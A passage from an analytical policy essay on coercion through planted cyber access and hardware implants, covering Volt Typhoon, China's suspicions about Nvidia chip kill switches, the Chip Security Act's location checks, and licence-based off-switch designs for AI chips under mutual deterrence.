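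However, *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) notes that Russia does not appear to have used its access to American infrastructure to attack, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Fear of American implants may have contributed, but Russia had many other reasons to avoid a direct fight with the United States. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that the implants were enough to prevent an attack, and thinks that without them Russia would still have had a 90% chance of holding back. Seeing no attack should raise the observer's confidence only to about 53%.

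### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group began entering infrastructure networks on the American mainland and Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, in mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, exposed the campaign in May 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

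This time the victim revealed the access. China denied any connection to the group, Volt Typhoon, and its officials often blamed criminals. The American government was sure enough of China's role to raise the matter directly with China. The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says* reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken told China's foreign minister in April 2024 that holding civilian infrastructure at risk was dangerous and escalatory. By then the United States and its allies had reported that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would put the start of the campaign before 2021.

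In December 2024 Chinese and American officials held a secret half-day meeting in Geneva, which the Wall Street Journal reported the following April. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* quotes a passage in which American officials say that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the Volt Typhoon hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said China was responsible. Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the Journal as calling the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, the Americans concluded that China wanted to scare the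 United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

This evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed American officials, and Wang may only have been complaining about Taiwan. But a diplomat who wanted to deny the hacking could have repeated the usual denial. The remarks were probably a deliberate hint, and they come closer than anything else in these cases to one government privately telling another what its planted access is for.

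This was easy for China because the United States had already found the hackers. China didn't have to prove they existed, only connect them with a demand. It said nothing that would help the Americans remove them, and it could keep denying the hacking in public.

No public evidence shows that the hint made the United States reduce its support for Taiwan. The main threat concerned a war that has not happened, so American leaders might still be more cautious if one began. So far, they have mostly treated the access as something to remove or punish. Mike Waltz, the first national security adviser of Trump's second term, called it "cyber time bombs" and wanted a more offensive response. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised to impose consequences on the states behind such operations.

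American threats have not worked any better on China. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, May 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon was still placing itself in power grids, water plants and transport systems. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour.

### Volt Typhoon's return after the 2024 takedown

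In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that helped Volt Typhoon hide. The group then relied more heavily on a system that researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports their findings, which Lumen published on 28 October.

Silent Train is a method of linking hijacked home routers, office equipment and other devices into short-lived chains. The hackers work through a chain to make themselves harder to trace, then take it apart. They could build a new one in less than two minutes, and an average session lasted about four hours. They have exploited more than 27 classes of device, some through zero-days. Lumen has warned hundreds of victims, including telecoms companies, defence contractors, and water and energy providers.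 *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities.

The hackers had been using Silent Train since late 2023, before Wang spoke in Geneva. China was apparently willing to let American officials understand why it was in their networks, while its hackers worked hard to hide how they got there. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that Lumen's observations did not cover all of the group's activity. The United States knows much more about Volt Typhoon than it did in 2023, but it still can't be sure it has found all of the hackers' access.

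### The dispute over cyber coercion

Scholars disagree about whether access of this kind can coerce anyone. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) addressed the question before any of these cases became public. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, describes the effectiveness of cyber deterrence as contested.

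Martin Libicki, who has written on cyberwar for RAND, uses "brandishing" to mean showing off an ability to attack. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) explains that cyber capabilities are hard to demonstrate. The most obvious way is to break into a rival's system and leave a calling card, hoping that someone tells the country's leaders. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), the report says brandishing should declare a capability, suggest when the state might use it, and indicate that it would do serious harm. By these criteria, the 2019 leak declared a capability but was vague about when the United States would use it. The hint in Geneva was clearer about the circumstances, at least as the Americans understood it.

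Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, gives another reason such threats may be weak. The victim of a cyberattack can't know in advance how much damage it will do, and leaders who are tempted to act aggressively tend to be optimists. Suppose one threat is certain to do 50 units of damage, while another has an even chance of doing none or 100. The average damage is the same, but an optimistic leader who thinks the second threat has an 80% chance of failing expects it to do only 20.

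Libicki also warns that talking about cyberattacks can make a state's other threats less frightening, because the rival may conclude that it will face a cyberattack instead of something worse. But he says a state doesn't have to threaten a specific reprisal. It may be enough for rivals to know that angering the United States could lead to one of many responses, including a cyberattack.

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, are more hopeful. They suggest that a state with many cyber weapons privately reveal one to its rival, along with a demand. The rival can repair the weakness that weapon exploits, but it learns how good the state's hackers are and has to worry about the weapons it hasn't seen. Giving up a valuable weapon also shows that the state is serious, and because the demand is private, the rival can give in without public embarrassment. Neuman and Poznansky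 accept that the rival may misread the message, and that revealing one weapon may expose others that use the same way in. They also expect such threats to win only limited concessions, since the United States, for example, wouldn't give up Hawaii to prevent a blackout.

Much of the disagreement is about what planted access is for. Ferren and colleagues think China wants leverage in peacetime as well as the ability to cause havoc in war. Lonergan and Poznansky put more weight on war, and think China is unlikely to use its access deliberately without a crisis or a war. The best way for the United States to prevent an attack, in their view, is therefore to deter the war itself. If the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, little would stop China from using whatever access it had against American bases. It might be more reluctant to attack civilian services, because doing so could make Americans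 angrier and more willing to fight.

CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a report on a 2026 exercise, shows how hard it can be to separate coercion from direct military advantage. The simulated attacker disrupted some systems and corrupted data in others, including AI software for planning military logistics. The report calls this coercion, but the resulting delays would help China in a war even if no US officials felt coerced.

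In *Coercion through Cyberspace*, Lindsay and Gartzke connect the subject with the Cold War idea of the stability-instability paradox. If fear of nuclear war keeps two states from fighting a major war, they may feel freer to act against each other in smaller ways. The three cases fit this pattern quite well, since the governments kept preparing to cause blackouts but did not cause any in each other's countries.

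Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argues that deterrence by punishment, which comes from nuclear strategy, suits cyberspace badly and that deterrence by denial would work better. This argument doesn't make state A's threat to use chip implants against state B any more believable, because denial in cybersecurity normally means defending your own networks so well that attacks on them fail. Under MAIM, state A would be the attacker, using the implants to make state B's project fail.

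### From networks to chips

The most important difference between these cases and a chip implant is that hackers who lose access to a network can often find another way in, while nobody can add a new hardware trojan to a chip's circuitry after delivery. A could still attack the chip's software, but that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

Volt Typhoon's two-minute recovery exaggerates the difference somewhat. In those two minutes the hackers rebuilt the chain of devices that hid them, but breaking into a well-defended power company again could take months. If hackers who lose their access have a 20% chance each month of regaining it, they have a 93% chance of regaining it within a year. If B discovers A's implants and replaces the affected chips, A has to wait until B buys more chips, and by then B will be suspicious. If that suspicion cuts A's chance of getting implants into the next generation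 to 25%, A will probably never regain what it lost.

Under Green and Long's tests, network access is often replaceable, but a chip implant usually isn't. China could hint at what Volt Typhoon was for without putting much of its access at risk, whereas a government with a single set of implants in B's best data centre would risk losing nearly all of its access by dropping a similar hint.

Replaceable access can also frighten a rival for longer. The United States can remove every intruder it finds and still expect more. B, however, can hope to end the threat from an implant by replacing its chips, provided it has a supplier that A can't reach. If all the good chips come from companies in A's country, B may suspect the new ones too. B would then be in a position more like that of the United States, even if A had no implants left.

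An implant may be the stronger threat in some other respects. Libicki says the pain of a cyberattack is roughly proportional to how long the victim takes to recover. Operators can often restore software from a copy, but they can't restore scarce chips that an implant has destroyed.

An implant might also leave less doubt about A's intentions. Spies and saboteurs often break into networks in the same way, which is partly why Microsoft had only medium confidence about what Volt Typhoon wanted. A hidden switch that could only disable a chip would be useless for spying, so B would know its purpose once it understood how the switch worked. This would make the threat clearer, but also more provocative. Vish wants the United States to treat access that has no value for espionage as unacceptable even if nobody has used it, and B could apply the same rule to implants in its own chips.

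The cases also show that a rival can come to believe in planted access without proof from the owner. American investigators found Volt Typhoon themselves, and they trusted their own evidence more than they would have trusted a Chinese claim to have access. If B's engineers found an implant, A would no longer need to persuade B that it existed and could just state its demands. But B would have reason to comply only until it had isolated or replaced the chips.

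Neuman and Poznansky's method would be hard to use with implants alone, because few states could have several independent ways of getting them into the same data centre. If A had both implants and network access, it could reveal some of its network access and keep the implants secret. B would learn that A's hackers had reached its data centre and might wonder what else they had done, while A would lose only access it had a fair chance of replacing. This would support a general fear of sabotage better than an unproven claim about chips. But it would not show B that any implants existed, and after learning of the intrusion, B's engineers might examine the chips as well.

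## How governments and buyers react to suspected switches in AI chips, and the open alternative

China's government has treated American AI chips as if they might contain remote switches, although nobody has publicly shown that they do. Its response gives some idea of how state B would react to a suspected implant.

### The Nvidia H20 dispute

The H20 is an AI accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". The regulator also wanted supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

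In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It named no experts and described no test that had found a switch in an H20.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). It told a Chinese newspaper the same thing the next day (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). In August, it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its chips have no kill switches and argues that they never should, because hackers would find them. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993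 and that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users didn't trust it.

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, since a company with a switch in its chips would deny it too. Nvidia also can't rule out that an intelligence agency tampered with its chips at a supplier. But it has a strong commercial reason not to cooperate with such a scheme. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said a confirmed backdoor would severely damage Nvidia's global business.

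Bloomberg News reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The policy loosened in January 2026, when China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip, according to people cited by the Washington Examiner. Lawfare describes China as both approving and throttling imports at this time.

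*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence by December 2026. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Security fears and industrial policy

China had some reason to worry in July 2025, when members of Congress were proposing to track exported chips. Even a chip with no hidden functions leaves its buyer dependent on a company that the US government can order to stop supplying replacements.

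The timing suggests that the regulator also wanted to steer buyers towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. It summoned Nvidia two weeks after the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume.

The January approvals are harder to explain as a security decision. A hidden switch in an H200 would do more harm than one in an H20, so a regulator that was sure Nvidia's chips contained switches probably would not have let three of the country's most important companies buy them. The explanation given at the time, that Beijing was balancing its need for AI against its wish to develop domestic chips, fits better.

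Nvidia may have satisfied the regulator in private. China may also have accepted a risk in commercial data centres that it would not accept in government ones, which would fit the advice reported in August. A company training a commercial model can tolerate a much higher chance of an implant than the 2% limit in the earlier military example, because it has less to lose from a shutdown.

The evidence is thin, but officials seem to have been mildly suspicious of the chips, using that suspicion when it suited their industrial policy and setting it aside when they needed them.

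### The Chip Security Act

The proposals that worried the regulator included the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced in May 2025 to catch smugglers. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips be able to verify their location.

Congress has since weakened the text. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extends the deadline to one year and requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them. The new wording is weaker because an inspector can secure a chip without adding anything to it.

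*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether smugglers have diverted a chip. Exporters could meet this requirement with periodic audits, regular declarations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or electronic location checks. The text says that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical hardware changes for location checks.

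That should reassure a foreign buyer somewhat, but it isn't a ban. The law wouldn't order the department to require a kill switch, but the department might still be able to require one under some other power. The amendment also directs the department to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and lets it require stronger mechanisms later. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, calculates from a similar committee text that these might not arrive until about four years after the law passed.

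The bill is now close to passing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it and two other chip bills. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported China's objections. The House speaker said in November that a consensus on limiting chip exports was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's.

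The electronic check in these proposals relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Frankfurt is in Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Frankfurt will take at least 59 milliseconds. But a slow network can also delay a reply, and a chip in an isolated data centre can't reply at all.

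The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him they could do it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, also says location checks are feasible, at a significant cost. It recommends combining electronic checks with physical inspections, but argues that the debate has paid too little attention to their shortcomings. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the added functions would give attackers new ways in.

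A location check doesn't stop a chip from working, so it would not by itself give the United States a means of sabotage. A state practising MAIM could use it for monitoring. If thousands of chips turned up at an unexpected site, that state might learn about a new AI project early enough to demand an explanation.

Nvidia now accepts more tracking than it did in 2025, when its August denial defended optional software that customers controlled. At the end of November 2026, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. The requirement is public, unlike a hidden switch, but a Chinese official who distrusted the earlier denial will still see it as a change for the worse.

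### Undocumented devices in solar inverters

Americans have similar suspicions about Chinese inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into a form the power grid can use. In *Major Concerns About Microelectronics*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett, Hanson and Giordano (2025) describe undocumented communication devices in some of these inverters. They say the devices could bypass firewalls, send data secretly or shut the equipment down, and call this "a latent kill switch".

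The public evidence that China planted undocumented radios as weapons is weak. The May 2025 news reports that started the alarm relied on unnamed sources, named no manufacturers and did not say how many devices there were. A manufacturer might also add a radio for remote maintenance and leave it out of the documentation. Such a radio could still be dangerous in a war, whatever its maker intended.

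In the inverter case, unlike the H20 dispute, people reportedly found an actual piece of hardware, but the response was much the same. Annett and colleagues want the United States to make the electronics for its military AI at home and to ban the use of foreign factories for critical parts. They also want the Pentagon to invest more in AI.

### Changing suppliers instead of stopping

There is no sign in either case that suspicion made a government restrain an AI project. China questioned the seller, discouraged some purchases and supported its own chipmakers. Chinese buyers kept acquiring American chips by other routes. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many buyers were evidently willing to run hardware that their own government had called a security risk, and to buy it from dealers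 they had even less reason to trust than Nvidia.

This shows that B is likely to try buying chips elsewhere first. If it can, it doesn't need to choose between abandoning its project and trusting suspect hardware. But this isn't a fair test of deterrence, because nobody told China to give up a project or face a shutdown, and Chinese leaders may have thought the risk too small to matter.

Each time B buys from a domestic supplier, the share of its computing power that contains A's implant also falls. Suppose B has 100 units of computing power, 80 of them in foreign chips that all contain the implant. Over the next year B adds another 100 units, 30 of them foreign. Even if all the new foreign chips contain the implant, that share falls from 80% to 55%. American policy is moving in the same direction. One of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least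 18 months, which would close the legal route by which an American implant could reach China's best data centres.

Smuggling partly reopens that route, but A would not know which chips smugglers were going to divert, so an implant added at the design stage would have to go into everyone's chips. If smugglers take 3% of production at random, about 32 implants go to other customers, including A's own companies, for every one that reaches B. Any of those customers might find one. A could instead work through a dealer who supplies B, as Israel reportedly did with Iran's centrifuge platforms, but it would then reach only the chips that dealer handles.

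Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. If A can persuade or order the operator to cut off a Chinese customer, it doesn't need an implant in those chips, and announcing the threat doesn't weaken it.

### The UN norm on hidden functions

A state that openly threatened to use an implant would be admitting to something most governments have said states should prevent. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for behaviour in cyberspace. One norm is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can have confidence in the products they buy, and should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report, and later UN groups reaffirmed the norms.

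The norm is voluntary, so no court would punish A for breaking it. The more serious harm would be to A's exporters, because even countries that had never quarrelled with A would learn that it was willing to plant switches in commercial chips, and would have reason to suspect their own. Other states caught doing the same could also point to A's admission.

States seldom harm themselves for nothing, so A's willingness to accept this diplomatic damage shows that it cares a great deal about B's project. But the damage makes the threat less believable than it might seem to, because a state that was bluffing about the implants would suffer just as much. A private threat would do A less damage, at least until B published it.

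### An off-switch that survives being announced

A declared off-switch is not secret, so A can demonstrate it whenever B likes. The most developed public design is in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). It is a form of offline licensing, in which a chip performs only as much work as its current licence allows. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

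Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout the chip. Each controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data from one part to another, and each makes its own decision about whether to allow it. Authorisation works in outline as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to work.
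2. The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, it raises its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the block stops.

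Each licence answers a fresh random number, so B can't save an old licence and use it again. Since the public key can only check signatures, B can't produce licences by taking the chip apart and reading it. Petrie estimates that a block needs under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

The chip stops when nobody renews its licence, so A never has to send it a signal. Isolating the data centre might defeat an implant that waits for a command, but it would make these chips run out of licences sooner, unless B found another way to carry the random numbers out and the licences in. Petrie accepts that operators of isolated data centres might worry about letting even about 10 kilobytes of data out each time, since the messages might contain secrets.

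Such a shutdown would also be slower and less destructive than an attack. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection wouldn't stop legitimate work. If A refused to renew them, both governments would have a few days to negotiate, and if they reached an agreement, the chips would be undamaged. But stored licences would weaken the threat. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier version that relied on a chip's built-in software, would ideally let chips hold several licences at once. A state with two months of licences stored could perhaps finish a training run before A's refusal took effect.

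The main doubt is whether B could remove the switch. B would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control, on every chip it wanted to free, which is much harder than defeating a single lock. But Petrie designed the system mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a hostile state as a more ambitious case. A state might have its own chip factories, secret knowledge of weaknesses in the encryption and years to experiment on chips it owned. The paper describes a design but reports no results from a manufactured chip or from an attempt to break one. Even if a manufacturer adopted the design now, developing the chips would take years, and replacing those already in use would take longer.

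### Who would hold the keys

Petrie leaves open who should decide when chips may run, but mentions national regulators or countries that have signed an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests a national regulator or a treaty body, which could use licences as a "pause button" for AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that states would hold jointly, the arrangement closest to what MAIM would need.

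The choice matters more than the circuitry. Petrie's design can require several parties to sign each licence. If any k out of n parties have to sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips. For chips in B's data centres, some possible arrangements are:

| Who must sign a licence | Who can stop B's chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A can stop them over an unrelated quarrel |
| Either A or B | Only B, since B can always sign | A has no threat |
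| Both A and B | A | The same as the first, unless B has this power over A's chips |
| Any two of A, B and a neutral body | A and the neutral body together | The neutral body may be slow or take sides |

A joint switch of the kind MAIM suggests would probably apply the third arrangement to both countries' chips. Each country could then stop the other's project, and both would know it. If A refused to renew B's licences, B could do the same to A within days.

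That balance may be less stable if one country is ahead, because a stoppage doesn't affect both equally. If A is a year ahead of B when both countries' chips stop, A loses the use of its lead until the stoppage ends, while B loses only the use of a project that was going to come second. B may therefore be tempted to start a stoppage for ordinary competitive reasons. The fourth arrangement reduces this temptation because neither country can stop the other's chips without persuading someone else that the other has crossed an agreed red line.

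It would also help with reassurance, because a rule that needs two signatures is more convincing than A's promise to leave B's chips running.

A thief who copied a signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would destroy the deterrent. If someone erased every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently, which a third country might want. Petrie proposes backups in several places, keys that only work together, and different keys for different batches of chips. These are sensible precautions against what NVIDIA calls a single point of failure, but an attack on the licensing service itself could still stop many chips at once.

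### Consent and the right to refuse

B has to agree to a declared switch, usually by buying the chip, and it may prefer not to. NVIDIA compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Few people would choose that car if another dealer sold one without the remote.

Suppose foreign chips with a declared switch are worth 100 to a buyer if they keep running, but the buyer loses 100 if someone stops them unfairly. Domestic chips without a switch are worth 60. The buyer should choose the foreign chips only if it thinks the chance of an unfair shutdown is below 20%. If the domestic chips improve until they are worth 90, the limit falls to 5%. Chips with a declared switch therefore become harder to sell as rival chips catch up.

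China accepted some Nvidia chips in 2026 despite its suspicions, so a technological lead can outweigh some distrust. But the switch it suspected probably didn't exist. Chips with a real switch under American control would be much harder to sell to China, especially after Beijing's protests against location checks. China might accept a switch more readily under a deal that also required American data centres to use the same kind of chips.

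Such a bargain would cover only the chips that both sides knew about. B could sign it, keep its declared data centres running on licensed chips and run a secret project on other chips. A would therefore need to know how many chips B had, including those B made itself or bought from smugglers. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips and their users. Laiba Rehman thinks this record could one day help to verify a treaty. It would not include Huawei's chips.

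With a good count of chips, a joint switch could at least give A some warning, because B would have to collect many unlicensed chips before it could ignore a refusal, and A might notice. Without a good count, the switch restrains only the projects that B has chosen to show.

### Proof that there is no second switch

B would also want to know that the declared switch was the only one. A could sell B chips with both a declared, jointly controlled switch and a secret one that A controlled alone. The declared switch might make the secret one harder to find, because B would expect the chip to contain circuits that could shut it down. B would have to check that those circuits accepted only the agreed keys.

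Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. The audit addresses the reason the foreign buyer failed in the laboratory tests, which was that it had no honest design file to compare with the chip. But B would have to see that file. The complete layout of a leading accelerator is among the most valuable secrets an American company owns, and B has its own chip industry.

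Inspecting a sample of the chips is expensive. If an implant is in 10% of the chips and inspectors never miss one, they must examine 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding it. If it is in 1%, they must examine 299. At the imaging speed of the earlier laboratory tests, 100 microscopes would take about a year to image even the smaller sample. A rich country could pay for that. An implant in only 1% of the chips probably couldn't stop a project for long, so B might reasonably settle for the smaller sample.

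How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was with nuclear weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it would risk, rather than a seismological finding. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

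Daley expects the same conflict over AI, because access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the argument applies at least as well to chips. If B's inspectors learn enough about an American accelerator to be sure it has no hidden switch, they may also learn how to copy it, or how to attack the accelerators in American data centres.

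If each country made its own chips, B's inspectors wouldn't need that access, and B would no longer fear a second switch. But A would have to check that the declared switch in B's chips worked, that B hadn't built in a way around it, and that B wasn't making other chips without it. A would need access to B's designs and factories to do this, and B would have the same reasons to refuse.
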